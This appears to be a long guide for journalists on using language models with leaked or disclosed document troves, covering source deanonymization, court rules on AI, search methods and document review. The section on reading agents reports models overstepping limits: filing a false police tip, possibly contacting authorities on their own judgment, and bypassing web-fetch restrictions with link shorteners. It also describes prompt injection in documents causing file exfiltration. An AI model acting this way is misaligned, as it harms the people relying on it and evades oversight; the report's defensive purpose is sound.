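Some sources also post or give interviews anonymously, and these can be traced as well. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tested how well language models can work out who wrote such material. So that they could check the answers, they used 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. A model removed names, web addresses and other direct identifiers, and an AI agent with web search tried to identify each person from a description. The agent named 226 of the 338 correctly (67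 percent) and 25 wrongly, and gave no answer for nearly all the rest. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

The researchers then tested the agent on people whose names really had been withheld. Anthropic had published partly redacted interviews with 125 scientists about their use of AI, and the agent worked on the 33 who had discussed their past research. It proposed 11 names. The researchers checked the matches by hand and judged nine to be right, though they could not be certain.

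For larger tests, Lermen and colleagues built a pipeline with four steps:

1. A model extracts identifying details from a person's posts, such as jobs, interests and places.
2. Software turns the details into an embedding and finds the candidates whose embeddings are closest.
3. A stronger model compares the likeliest candidates and picks one, or none.
4. The system scores its confidence in the match and stays silent below a chosen threshold.

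A language-model pipeline had to match 987 LinkedIn profiles to the right accounts among about 89,000 Hacker News users. With the threshold set so that 99 percent of its answers were correct, it found 45 percent of the matches. Embeddings alone found 4 percent, and an older statistical method, first used to identify anonymized Netflix customers, found 0.1 percent. Most of the gain came from the model's reasoning about a shortlist of candidate accounts.

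More text made people much easier to match. In another test, the researchers split the activity of each of 9,781 Reddit users into two profiles and tried to match the pairs using only the films the users had reviewed. At 90 percent precision, the system matched 3 percent of people whose profiles shared one film and 48 percent of those whose profiles shared ten or more.

### How far the results apply to whistleblowers

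Whistleblowers are likely to be more careful than the people in these tests. CyberScoop's *LLMs are getting better at unmasking people online* notes that the study's subjects were not trying to hide, and someone who links an account to LinkedIn has probably posted freely under it. A source who has sent a reporter three short messages gives a model much less text to work from. Lermen and colleagues accept that their recall figures may be too high for the real world, though they expect the rate of wrong guesses to be similar there. They also cite research in which the best models struggled to identify people in anonymised court decisions.

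An employer, however, starts with a much shorter list of suspects. In the Hacker News test, recall at 90 percent precision rose from 55 to 68 percent when the pool shrank from 89,000 accounts to 1,000. An employer may have only a few hundred people to consider, along with years of their emails for comparison and a record of the files they opened. The study did not test these conditions, so it is hard to say how much they would help an employer identify a source. I would guess quite a lot if the source writes at length about their own work, and little if the source only passes on documents.

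Daniel Paleka, one of the study's authors, told CyberScoop that people can no longer rely on nobody being willing to spend hours or days identifying them. A large company could always spend days tracing a damaging leak, so cheaper searches matter more for the sources of minor stories and for former employees who criticise the company on forums, whom nobody would previously have bothered to trace.

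Wrong answers are also more serious in a leak hunt. The high precision figures come from tests in which the right person was always among the candidates. If the leaker is a contractor who isn't on the company's list, everyone the system names is innocent.

### Paraphrasing, withholding and rewriting

Paraphrasing a document removes its exact wording, which a company can use to identify a leaker if it gave each recipient a slightly different copy. But a system that searches by meaning can often still match the paraphrase to the document. Leaving out details that only a few people knew, such as a figure or meeting date, protects the source better. The reporter can build the story on facts from widely circulated files instead, though the omitted details are often what convinces readers that the document is real. If the reporter finds one of these details elsewhere, such as in a court filing,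 they can print it without pointing to the source.

Publishing a redacted document can still reveal sensitive information. *A False Sense of Privacy* (Xin, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2025) argues that removing names and other explicit identifiers leaves enough meaning in a text to re-identify people. Visible redactions can also draw attention to the sensitive parts, according to *Truthful Text Sanitization Guided by Inference Attacks* (2024).

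A source's own writing, such as a complaint or a resignation letter, can give them away through its style too. Ordinary paraphrasing may preserve that style, as *Aggregation-Aware Synthetic Text Generation Against Authorship Re-Identification* (2026) notes. Some tools target style directly. *I Am No One* (2026) reports a rewriting method that cut an attacker's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 77 to 35, even after the attacker retrained on rewritten texts. A rival method also hid the author of one sample blog post, but it reduced the post to a single sentence and lost most of the meaning.

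A score of 35 is still a risk for a source who could lose their career. Rewriting also doesn't hide what the source knew, which someone searching access logs could use to identify them, so it is most useful for statements that contain little inside knowledge. Investigators should do the rewriting on a local model, keep the original unchanged, and not present the published version as a direct quotation.

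Investigators can also check whether a draft would reveal a source before they publish it. *Re-identification of De-identified Documents with Autoregressive Infilling* (2025) suggests using re-identification models to test documents before release. A newsroom could ask a local model what each paragraph implies about the source's team, seniority and location, and then ask the source to check the draft. Even if the model finds nothing, the draft may still be unsafe, because the company has records the newsroom lacks.

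### Protective orders

Lawyers who obtain documents in discovery often hold them under a protective order, and some judges now use these orders to restrict AI. In *Archie Morgan v. V2X, Inc* (Dominguez Braswell, 2026), a discrimination case in which the plaintiff had no lawyer, a magistrate judge in Colorado set such terms. Neither side may put confidential information into an AI tool unless a contract bars the provider from training on it and from passing it on, except where passing it on is essential to the service. The provider must also delete the information on request, and the party must keep written proof of these terms.

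The judge acknowledged that this would rule out most, if not all, free and cheap tools and put people without lawyers at a disadvantage. Morgan also had to name any AI tool that had already received confidential files. Morgan had argued that the choice of tool would reveal legal strategy, but did not explain how.

Other courts have set different limits. Five days earlier, a Kansas court in *Jeffries v. Harcros Chemicals* barred public AI tools for all discovery documents, including those not marked confidential, according to Akin Gump's *Federal Courts Issue Diverging Rulings on the Use of Generative AI*. A Minnesota order of July 2025 barred generative AI platforms for confidential data, with no exception for secure business services, according to the law firm Fredrikson. Two orders in Washington state base their limits on whether anyone outside the order keeps rights to the data, according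 to Bush, in *4 Emerging Approaches to AI Protective Order Language*.

A model on the law firm's own computers would easily satisfy the Colorado and Washington terms, because no outside provider receives anything. It is less clear whether it would satisfy the Minnesota order. A sample clause from the law firm Nelson Mullins avoids this doubt by listing self-hosted models as permitted. Lawyers who expect to use a model should ask for similar wording at the start of a case, before the documents arrive.

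### Privilege and consumer chatbots

In February 2026, a federal court in New York considered whether a person's chats with an AI are protected from disclosure to the opposing side. Prosecutors had charged Bradley Heppner, an executive, with defrauding investors of more than $150 million. After receiving a grand jury subpoena, Heppner used Claude to prepare reports on possible defences, which his lawyers had not suggested he do. FBI agents who searched his home seized about 31 documents recording these exchanges. His lawyers argued that the documents were protected by attorney-client privilege and by the work-product doctrine, which shields material prepared for litigation.

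In *United States of America v. Bradley Heppner*, Rakoff (2026) ruled that neither attorney-client privilege nor work-product protection covered the records of Heppner's chats with Claude. The judge reasoned that Claude is not a lawyer and that the chats were not confidential, because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed it to train on them and disclose them to third parties, including regulators. Sending the chats to his lawyers afterwards did not make them privileged. Heppner also lost the privilege in anything his lawyers had told him that he typed into Claude. The work-product claim failed because his lawyers had neither prepared the records nor asked for them.

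Rakoff wrote that if the lawyers had directed Heppner to use Claude, Claude "might arguably" have counted as their agent, like an expert a law firm hires. The decision's reasoning on confidentiality depends on a consumer privacy policy, so a business contract that forbids training and disclosure could lead to a different result.

In Morgan's case, Judge Dominguez Braswell took a different view of AI and privacy, pointing out that email also passes through outside companies and people still expect it to be private. Under the federal rules for civil cases, a person's own preparation for trial can be work product, and sharing it with an AI provider does not waive the protection unless an opponent is likely to obtain it. The two rulings, neither of which binds other judges, are partly compatible because Heppner had lawyers in a criminal case, whereas Morgan was representing himself in a civil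 one.

A whistleblower who drafts a complaint with a consumer chatbot before seeing a lawyer is in much the same position as Heppner. It is safer to see the lawyer first and let the lawyer choose the tool. A local model would not necessarily have protected Heppner. The agents took the records from his home and did not need Anthropic's help, so a local program that saves its chat history would have left the same evidence.

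### Why a reading agent needs no email or web access

An agent is a model that can take actions, such as running programs, opening web pages or sending messages. Agents are useful for working through a trove of documents because they can search, read and take notes for hours, but none of that requires contact with the outside world.

On July 18, 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic model, submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website, filling in a form to indicate that it might have information about the case. Anthropic had told it to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The tip was marked as spam and never reached investigators. The police learned of it only when Anthropic told them on October 7, more than eleven weeks later.

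This is only indirect evidence about agents that search troves of documents, because the model was not reading accusations. But it shows that a model can send police a false statement about a crime without being asked. An agent reading a company's files will come across many apparent crimes, including some that rest on forged or misunderstood documents. VentureBeat's *Anthropic faces backlash to Claude 4 Opus behavior* reports that Anthropic was criticised in 2025 because an earlier model, Claude Opus 4, might contact the authorities or the press about behaviour it judged immoral. If a newsroom's agent did that, it could accuse an innocent person and reveal the investigation.

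Telling the agent not to contact anyone is weak protection. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases where Claude used link-shortening services to get around limits on its web-fetching tool, and others where it worked around a restriction to reach data behind a token or a fee. Anthropic said the real-world impact was minimal, but it cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026). An investigator can cut off the agent's live web access from the start.

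Documents can also contain planted instructions, which a model may follow because it does not reliably distinguish its user's request from text in the files it reads. This is known as prompt injection, and Freedom of the Press Foundation's *The S in LLM stands for security* calls it an unsolved problem. If the model can send email, a sentence planted in a memo could make it send the files to a stranger. If it has no outside connection, the damage is limited to bad answers and corrupted notes, which people can check.

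A web search can give an investigation away. Searching for the code name of an unannounced project reveals to the search company that someone knows it, and opening a link from a leaked email can leave a record on a server run by the company under investigation. A person should do these lookups separately, after thinking about who will see them. The agent needs a read-only copy of the documents and a folder for its notes. If it uses a commercial model, the machine has to connect to the model's provider, and a firewall should block all other connections.

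## Making the files searchable and finding documents

A model can search only the text that software has extracted from the files. The files are usually a mixture of scans, emails, spreadsheets and slides, and making them searchable takes several steps. Each step loses information, and the loss is easy to overlook because a search that misses a badly scanned memo gives the same empty result as a search for a memo that never existed.

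### Extracting the text

Optical character recognition (OCR) software turns a picture of a page into text. It handles clean print well but struggles with handwriting, faint photocopies and tables, where it may get every number right without preserving which column each one came from. *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* (2026) uses 2,250 questions that hired people wrote about 800 PDFs from DocumentCloud, a site where newsrooms publish source documents. The running text alone was enough to answer only 42 percent of the questions. For the rest, it helped to see a table, the layout of a form or a mark such as a ticked box.

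*OfficeQA Pro* (Databricks AI Research, 2026) tested leading agents on 89,000 pages of US Treasury bulletins spanning almost a century. The agents had all the documents but answered only 34.1 percent of the questions correctly on average. Converting the pages into better-structured text improved scores by 16.1 percent in relative terms, which would lift a score of 34 to about 40. Databricks sells the conversion tool, but its finding that better-structured text helps is believable.

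Simple programs sometimes extract data more reliably than generative AI. The Californian newsroom CalMatters tried generative AI on disclosure forms, could not get reliable data and went back to PDF Plumber, a free program, according to GIJN's *Tips for Using AI as a Reporting Tool to Uncover Wrongdoing*. When a simple program fails, it usually leaves a blank or obvious garbage, but a model may fill the gap with a plausible but wrong number.

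Photographs inside PDFs have no text to search. Reporters at the New York Times faced this problem with the three million pages on Jeffrey Epstein that the US Justice Department released in January 2026. They used one model to find the pictures and another to write searchable captions, as Nguyen, Freedman and colleagues (2026) explain in *Epstein Files Engine*.

Before going further, an investigator should compare a few dozen pages of different kinds with their extracted text, and list every file that yielded little or no text. Someone has to read those files by eye or scan them again.

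### Removing duplicates

The same email appears in the mailbox of everyone who received it, and companies often hand over the same file several times. Comparing hashes finds identical files, but two scans of the same sheet of paper have different hashes. The Times team therefore built a tool called Diff, which combines an embedding of a page's text with a small fingerprint of its image. Diff flagged a page as a duplicate when its similarity to the most similar other page was at least 0.92, where 1 means identical.

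Nguyen and colleagues later checked 400 pairs of pages by hand. At the 0.92 threshold, Diff had a recall of 86 percent but a precision of only 28 percent. Raising the threshold to 0.97 lifted precision to 64 percent and cut recall to 26 percent. Diff had flagged about 630,000 pages as duplicates, so roughly 450,000 were not true duplicates. The sample query in the paper leaves flagged pages out of the results, so a reporter who uses it would not see these pages, which may contain new material.

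Some of the false matches were two copies of one page with different redactions, so one copy could reveal a name that the other hid. Grouping near-duplicates and keeping them all searchable is safer than deleting any. Deleting exact copies can also destroy evidence, because the copy of a memo in a chief executive's mailbox may be the only sign that the executive received it.

### Rebuilding email threads

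A reply's email headers normally identify the message it answers, so software can use them to put a conversation back in order. Converting emails to plain text often discards these headers. Sun, Rahmfeld and colleagues (2026) built *EnterpriseRAG-Bench*, a test collection of about 500,000 documents from an invented technology company, and acknowledge that its flat file format cannot represent the nested replies of real email.

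A reply such as "Fine, go ahead" can't be understood without the rest of its email thread, and a search for the topic won't find it. Replies also quote earlier messages, so a sentence that one person wrote can turn up in twenty later emails, and a model may attribute it to whoever forwarded it last. If the trove holds only printed emails, software has to rebuild the threads by matching subject lines, dates and quoted text, which involves guesswork.

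Rebuilding threads can also reveal missing messages. If a reply quotes a message that appears nowhere else in the files, the original may have been deleted, withheld or never collected.

### Splitting and embedding

Most search systems then cut documents into passages. *BM25 Wins at Scale* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used passages of 1,200 tokens that overlapped by 100. A cut can separate a table from its heading, or the word "they" from the name of the pharmacy it refers to. In the paper's smallest collection, the top five passages from a keyword search included at least one relevant passage for 94.7 percent of the answerable questions, but all the relevant passages for only 56.4 percent. An answer based on part of the evidence can look complete, so each passage should carry its file's title, date and hash, and the model should be able to open the whole document.

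Software then computes an embedding for each passage. Embeddings capture exact details poorly, so memos about two different batches of the same drug may have nearly identical embeddings. Sun and colleagues suspect that embedding models also handle project codenames and internal acronyms badly, because the models were trained mostly on public web pages.

### Keyword search and search by meaning

Modern keyword search ranks its results. The standard formula, BM25, gives a document a higher score if it contains the query's words often, especially words that are rare in the rest of the collection, and adjusts for the document's length. It needs no language model and takes very little computing power.

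Wang and colleagues tested it on the collection that Sun's team had built. They kept the same 500 questions and the documents needed to answer them, and added more and more irrelevant documents. They used one open-weight model, Qwen3.6-27B, to write all the answers. The scores below measure how complete the answers were out of 100, and wrong answers scored zero.

| Documents | Tokens | Ranked keyword search | Search by embeddings | Agent browsing the files |
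|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,144 | 1.7 million | 74.7 | 58.1 | 77.4 |
| 6,980 | 8.5 million | 70.1 | 51.0 | 69.9 |
| 42,587 | 50 million | 61.2 | 40.7 | 58.9 |
| 511,959 | 601 million | 50.5 | 29.9 | 30.7 |

Every method got worse as the collection grew, but keyword search declined most slowly. The test favours keyword search because the questions contain many exact names, and the collection includes decoys that resemble the right document in meaning but give the wrong date or decision. Wang's team also used a small embedding model. When they reworded the questions, keyword search lost ground but stayed ahead of embeddings.

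Sun and colleagues tested a larger commercial embedding model on the full collection, and keyword search again did better, with 68.8 percent of answers correct compared with 51.4 percent for embeddings. Keyword search did better even on the 125 questions they had phrased to avoid the documents' own words, with 44.8 percent correct compared with 32.8 percent.

Search by meaning may still be useful, since these tests covered only one invented company, whose documents don't mix languages as the Luanda Leaks did. But an investigator who has only an embedding search, as in many products for chatting with documents, should add a keyword search before trusting an empty result.

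### Loading everything into one context

If a set of documents is small enough to fit in the model's input, the investigator can skip the search and give the model all the text at once. This avoids the risk that a search will miss an important document, though the model may still overlook material in the middle of a long input.

The number of files that fit in a model's context depends on their length in tokens. Documents in Wang's collection average 1,200 to 1,500 tokens, so a context of a million tokens would hold roughly 700 to 850 of them. The 800 PDFs from DocumentCloud come to 12.2 million tokens because some run to hundreds of pages.

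A model can get around the limit by writing a program that splits the collection and sends the pieces to further copies of a model. In *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 read more than 270 million tokens this way to answer 500 questions about the PDFs, which cost $850. It got 70.5 percent right, compared with 80.6 percent when the same model used an ordinary keyword search tool.

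### Agents that plan their own searches

An agent searches repeatedly, using the results of each query to write a better one, until it judges that it has enough. *Beyond Semantic Similarity* (Esfandiarpoor, Osmulski and colleagues, 2026) compared agents against a single search that used the same embeddings. The best agent scored 8.7 points higher on a 100-point scale for how well it ranked relevant documents. The agents took 107 seconds per question on average, compared with 0.67 for the single search, and read about 764,000 tokens.

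The agent's tools matter as much as its persistence. In a different paper also titled *Beyond Semantic Similarity*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents only command-line tools that look for exact strings and open files. On about 100,000 web documents, Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 80 percent of questions correctly with these tools and 69 percent with an embedding search. But when the researchers expanded the collection to 400,000 documents, accuracy on a sample of 100 questions fell to 37.5 percent, and the agent reached its tool-call limit on 20 of them.

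Wang and colleagues prevented this collapse by giving an agent ranked keyword search as its tool. On 150 questions over the full half-million documents, this agent scored 69.4, compared with 54.8 for a single keyword search and 36.9 for an agent that browsed the files. It read about a ninth as many tokens as the browsing agent, and it also scored highest on the smallest collection.

An agent can answer a question correctly without finding every relevant document. When Li and colleagues tested a smaller model, the agent with command-line tools found only 28 percent of the relevant documents on average but answered 73 percent of questions correctly. An agent with embedding search found 57 percent of the documents but answered only 45 percent of questions correctly. The command-line agent got more out of the documents it did find. That suits a reporter who needs one memo, but not someone who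 wants to claim that no such memo exists. Wang's team also saw agents give unsupported answers when the collection did not contain the answer, while systems that searched only once usually declined to answer.

An index of names can help an agent follow connections between documents. Jeong, Jauhar and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Entities*, made a page for every person, project or product that appears in more than one document, with links to those documents. Agents that could use these pages as well as the raw files scored 6.4 to 11.7 points higher than agents that searched only the raw files, and read 34 to 57 percent fewer tokens.

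Building the index for 2,819 documents cost up to $4,732 with the most expensive model and up to $75 with the cheapest. Even at the lower rate, indexing the opioid archive's 6.6 million documents would cost about $175,000. Small free programs that recognise names produced an index that worked about as well. An index of people gathers scattered personal details in one place, so it needs at least as much protection as the original files.

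Reporters are still useful for searching documents. In *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?*, Gemini 3 Pro and a group of people used the same keyword search tool, and each answered 82.2 percent of questions correctly. The people answered 54 questions that the model got wrong, and the model answered 53 that the people got wrong. After the first query, the people had found about half the answers and the model had found 12 percent. A reporter who suggests the first few searches and then lets the agent continue would probably do better than either alone.

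### Reading and answering

After the search, a model reads the results and writes an answer. Across all the agents in that study, 36 percent of errors came from finding the wrong document, 23 percent from opening the right document at the wrong page, and 29 percent from misreading the right page. In most of the remaining cases, the agent gave up.

Models are weak at counting and adding up when they have to read every record themselves. Gruenbaum, Porat and colleagues (2026), in *Era by Eon*, generated the records of a fictional financial-technology company, including 3,000 support tickets and 3,506 recorded calls, and asked questions such as what percentage of each class of customers had an urgent ticket open. GPT-6 Astra answered 8 of 27 questions when it couldn't run code and 24 when it could. A script can read every record and do the arithmetic, and a person can check the script.

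Code helped much less when the obvious record was wrong. In one question, the sales database said that a customer had dropped a purchase because of timing, but on a recorded call the customer blamed an outage. The best agent got 18 of 24 attempts at such questions right, and four of the six models never got more than 6. The hardest questions required picking out one of several similar records, such as which of three renewal offers a customer had signed. On two such questions, the agents together were right once in 84 attempts. Investigators often face both problems, because large document collections are full of drafts, superseded versions and official explanations that somebody contradicts elsewhere.

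### A test on a newsroom laptop

Most of these systems ran on commercial models or large servers, which may be out of the question for a confidential leak. Hagar, Diakopoulos and Gilbert (2025), in *On-Premise AI for the Newsroom*, tested what a reporter could do with a MacBook Air with 24 GB of memory and no cloud service. Their system works in five stages:

1. The model reads the openings and snippets of the documents and writes an outline of the collection's topics and gaps.
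2. From the outline, it plans five to seven separate lines of inquiry, each with goals and suggested searches.
3. It pursues each line on its own, using an embedding search, and writes a report in which every claim carries a code that points to the source passage.
4. A model scores each report for relevance and coverage, and only those that pass go forward.
5. The model merges the surviving reports into one brief.

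A run usually took two to three hours. The system saved the output of every stage, so a reporter could trace a sentence in the brief back to a passage.

The researchers used one collection of 64 news articles, academic papers and technical reports that Wikipedia cites on the environmental impact of AI to simulate a reporter getting up to speed on a subject. They used another collection of 292 legal filings, building designs, permits and letters about Donald Trump's golf course in Aberdeen, Scotland, to simulate a search for leads.

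They tried three open-weight models: Google's Gemma 3 12B, Alibaba's Qwen 3 14B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B. The number before the "B" is the model's size in billions of parameters, the values it learns in training. They compressed all three models to fit in memory, then checked the reports claim by claim. The hallucination index in the table is the average number of points per report, with one point for a minor invented claim, two for a major one and three for a critical one.

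| Model | Collection | Claims supported | Hallucination index | Invalid citations | Plan completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 14B | AI and environment | 95% | 1.83 | 0% | 100% |
| Gemma 3 12B | AI and environment | 100% | 8.57 | 10% | 79% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | AI and environment | 92% | 22.50 | 0% | 100% |
| Qwen 3 14B | Golf course | 98% | 1.00 | 0% | 100% |
| Gemma 3 12B | Golf course | did not run | | | |
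| GPT-OSS 20B | Golf course | 100% | 1.50 | 0% | 100% |

Gemma ran out of memory on the golf course files during the first stage. Its other row shows every claim as supported but also a high hallucination index, which looks contradictory. The support rate probably leaves out claims without citations, so the index is the better guide.

GPT-OSS did well on the golf course documents and very badly on those about AI and the environment, where it kept referring to documents and facts that its searches had never turned up. It apparently did this because it knew the subject from training, while the golf course was obscure enough that it had little to add. Such a model is therefore riskier to use on documents about a famous scandal than on documents about an unknown firm. A working citation code also doesn't show that the uncited sentence next to it is supported.

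In the golf course files, the searches focused on building plans and permits and missed less typical documents that might have been valuable. The first-stage outline probably contributed to this, because the system pursues no line of inquiry on topics missing from the outline. The "plan completed" column would not show these omissions, since it counts only the goals the model generated. The researchers also did not measure how many relevant documents the system missed.

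Scanning errors sometimes kept the models from finding relevant passages, although the models also extracted exact figures from mangled tables and corrected small mistakes. The corrections help a reporter find a document, but the reporter should take any figures from the scan.

Merging the reports made things worse. Nothing in the system corrects mistakes, so an invented claim in one report passes unchanged into the final brief. Qwen, the most reliable model, also added two severe hallucinations and an invalid citation while merging the golf course reports. Even a low error rate adds up over a document. If 98 percent of claims are supported and errors are independent, a brief with 20 claims has about a one in three chance of containing at least one unsupported claim. At 95 percent, the chance is nearly two in three. It is better for a person to check the separate reports and write the brief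 from them.

Hagar and colleagues ran each combination only a few times, and they warn that small models' results vary from run to run. Their two collections are also tiny compared with real troves of documents.

### What newer open-weight models change

The open-weight models of 2026 can search much larger collections. The agent in Wang's study that scored 69.4 over half a million documents used Qwen3.6-27B, which has about twice as many parameters as the Qwen model on the laptop. Jeong and colleagues found that the index of names also helped a later model, Qwen3.8-27B, at every collection size they tried. A 27-billion-parameter model compressed to four bits per parameter takes up about 14 GB, so it could fit on the same laptop, with less memory left for documents. It would probably be slow, because an agent may read 100,000 tokens to answer one question.

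Open models still trailed the best commercial ones in the tests by Esfandiarpoor and colleagues. Claude Opus 4.5 ranked documents better than GPT-OSS 120B, a larger relative of the model on the laptop, by 2.8 points on business documents and 9.5 points on questions that needed more reasoning. On the business documents, Opus made 9.2 searches per question and GPT-OSS made 2.4, so the open model may have done worse partly because it stopped too early. An investigator can tell a local agent to keep searching, or run it several times with different starting queries.

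None of these studies counted invented claims in long reports the way Hagar's team did, so it is unclear how much the newer models have improved on that. They also don't use real private archives. Sun and colleagues note that nobody can publish a real company's files at this scale without breaching confidentiality, so the large tests use invented companies. Invented files are tidier than real ones, and their chat threads seldom wander off the subject.

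### Three million pages at the New York Times

The best public evidence from a real investigation comes from the Times's work on the Epstein files. The files were already public, so the paper could use cloud software without endangering a source. Its Epstein Files Engine is an agent that turns a reporter's question into database queries. For a question about a person, it searches the released pages for the name and its variants, then the paper's archive, then headlines from other outlets. It then writes a cited report on what seems to be new.

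More than 100 journalists asked the Engine about 4,500 questions between February and mid-June 2026. They asked for profiles of named people, unreported payments, timelines of contact between two people and coded language. About 60 of the resulting reports were substantial, and at least 20 contributed to published articles. The Times told its reporters not to trust any statistics from the Engine, to treat its reports as fallible, and to check findings against the cited documents and add their own reporting. The usage figures show that reporters found the Engine useful. However, Nguyen and colleagues, who built it, did not compare it with a simpler search or measure what it missed, so the figures don't show whether it found most of what was there.

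### Choosing a method

For collections of up to about 500,000 tokens, or a few hundred short documents, the simplest approach is to load everything into one context. For larger collections, the best choice on current evidence is an agent with ranked keyword search, plus search by meaning as a second tool. An index of names is worth building when reporters will ask many questions about the same collection. An agent that only browses folders is adequate for a few thousand documents but a poor choice for hundreds of thousands.

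The type of question matters as much as the size:

| Question | Method | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Where does a known name or code word appear? | Keyword search, without a model | Scanning errors and spelling variants |
| What does the trove hold on a subject whose jargon is unfamiliar? | An agent with keyword search and search by meaning | Concentrating on the commonest topics |
| How many, how much or how often? | Code run on an extracted table | Bad extraction and duplicates |
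| Why did the company do something? | An agent to find candidates, a person to read them | The official record may be wrong |
| Which of several versions did the company act on? | A person, with every version side by side | The model picks a plausible draft |
| Is there any document that says this? | A judgement on every document in turn | Cost, and gaps in the trove itself |

Investigators should first test any search method on documents they already know are in the collection. They can pick twenty, including a bad scan, a spreadsheet and a one-line reply, and write a question for each without using the document's own words. If the system misses six, it will probably also miss many of the documents they don't know about.

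## Sorting every document against a written standard

An investigator who wants to report how many of a company's memos raised a safety concern, or that none did, needs the model to read every file and label it against the same standard. A search isn't enough because the files it doesn't return go unlabeled. Lawyers call labeling every file this way first-level review, and teams of them used to do it by hand.

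The standard can be the one lawyers give to human reviewers. Omrani, Yang and colleagues ran an early test in *Beyond the Bar* (2024), giving GPT-4 a review protocol without tuning it to the case. Several of them worked at the legal software company Relativity. The model found 96 percent of the responsive documents, but only 60 percent of the documents it flagged were responsive. Better instructions can reduce the false positives.

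### Writing the standard

Suppose an investigator has the files of a drug distributor. US rules require distributors to report suspicious orders of opioids to the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), and the investigator suspects that this one did not. Two possible standards give very different results on four invented documents:

| Document | "Mentions opioid sales" | "Shows that someone at the company knew of a breach of federal rules" |
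|---|---|---|
| Sales report: oxycodone revenue in Ohio rose 12 percent | Yes | No |
| Training slide: staff must report suspicious opioid orders to the DEA | Unclear | No |
| Email: "Tampa's oxycodone order has tripled again. We should have reported them in March." | Yes | Yes |
| Email: "Hold the Tampa report until the quarter closes." | No | Probably |

A model applying the vague standard would flag a large part of any drug distributor's files and still miss the last email, which may be the most damaging of the four. With the precise standard it would find that email, but only if it knew what the Tampa report was, so the instructions need background as well as a definition. Relativity's review tool, aiR for Review, has separate boxes for an overview of the case, the people involved and their aliases, organisations, unusual terms and the criteria.

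Precise wording also raises new questions, such as whether a suspicion counts as knowledge. Keeling's *Results Are In* describes a real standard of this kind. According to Cameron's *Gen AI TAR*, lawyers used it in a comparison on 45,004 documents from the public archive of the drug maker Mallinckrodt. A document had to contain evidence about compliance with federal requirements, violation of them or reckless disregard for them, so mentioning opioids or sales was not enough. The training slide might well meet this standard because it concerns compliance, so the investigator has to decide in advance whether to include such documents.

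### Testing and freezing the instructions

The usual procedure has six steps:

1. Write the standard, with background and examples of documents that qualify and documents that nearly do.
2. Have someone who knows the subject label a sample by hand.
3. Run the model on the sample, read every disagreement and revise the instructions.
4. Test the revised instructions on labelled documents that played no part in the revisions.
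5. Freeze the instructions, the model version and its settings.
6. Run the model on everything, and store its label, its reason and a supporting quotation for each document.

*Case Study* (Emory, 2025) shows why the fourth step matters. Emory's team had 7,100 documents that other parties in a lawsuit had handed over. Reviewers had already tagged them all for one broad issue, and the senior lawyers now needed to sort them into nine narrower ones. The lawyers chose 10 to 15 key examples of each issue and split them into two halves. They revised the model's instructions over four rounds using the first half, then used the second half to check whether the instructions also worked on examples they hadn't been fitted to. A third set was drawn at random until it included 20 documents relevant to at least one issue.

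Performance fell somewhat on the second set and varied by issue on the third. By round four, the instructions for the ninth issue scored perfectly on the first set, but the lawyers still had to add keyword searches and filters for that issue on the full collection. A perfect score on the documents used for revision is therefore weak evidence that the instructions will work well on the full collection.

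The tool processed 6,622 of the 7,100 documents without error and assigned 4,618 of them to none of the nine issues. Emory's team sampled those 4,618 and found that 9 percent of the sample was relevant, though of low importance, which would be roughly 400 documents across the full set. The team accepted this because it wanted to decide what senior lawyers should read first. Results with this many misses would be a poor basis for claiming that no document of a given kind exists.

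When the model and a person disagree, the person may be wrong. In the study of 1,600 documents described below, the first trial of 50 produced six disagreements, and the lawyers decided that the tool was right in five of them. An investigator who changes the instructions to match every human label will write the reviewers' mistakes into them.

Freezing the instructions matters because changing them partway through means that early and late documents are judged by different standards. Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues, some of whom have worked at Relativity, describe a similar procedure in the Journal of Technology Law & Policy's *13th Annual UF Law E-Discovery Conference* (2026). They advise testing again whenever the instructions, the underlying model or the collection changes substantially. An investigator who uses a commercial model should record its exact version, because providers replace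 their models. Saving the instructions in a file and recording its hash lets the investigator show later that nobody altered them. Lawyers have a reason to keep that file confidential, since it can reveal their strategy to an opponent.

The model's stated reasons help people find faults in the instructions. But Ahmadia and colleagues warn that these reasons may not reflect how the model reached its label, and that they can make reviewers trust it too much. Quotations are easier to check because a simple program can search the file for the exact words.

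### How newsrooms have used the method

In February 2025 the investigative newsroom ProPublica examined a database of more than 3,400 National Science Foundation grants that Senator Ted Cruz had labelled "woke", to find out why each grant was on the list. Ornstein, ProPublica's managing editor, published part of the prompt that March. For each grant, the model had to describe what might seem "woke" about it, explain why Cruz's office might have put it in a particular category, and quote the passage that supported the explanation. It had to leave the description blank if the answer was unclear.

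One $470,000 grant was for research on the evolution of mint plants. As far as the reporters could tell, it was on the list because its application used the word "diversify" about plants and "female" about a young scientist on the team. A project to develop a device for severe bleeding used the words "victims" and "trauma". ProPublica's staff confirmed every detail before publication and contacted the people and agencies they named.

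The prompt told the model that someone had already singled out these grants as ideological, which encouraged it to give an explanation even where there was no good one. The model could only guess at why Cruz's staff had chosen them. Letting it leave the answer blank and requiring a quotation reduced the risk of unfounded explanations. Willison (2025) argues in *How ProPublica Uses AI Responsibly in Its Investigations* that journalists are well placed to use models this way because they already work with unreliable sources.

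ProPublica's earlier project, in 2023 with the Salt Lake Tribune, was a more typical sorting task. The reporters used a model to find cases of sexual misconduct in the disciplinary records of Utah's licensing agency, which cover many kinds of violation. They gave it examples of confirmed cases and keywords to look for, and two reporters then checked each result against licensing records. The Salt Lake Tribune (2023) reported that the state had disciplined nearly 200 mental health professionals since 2012, more than a third of them for sexual misconduct.

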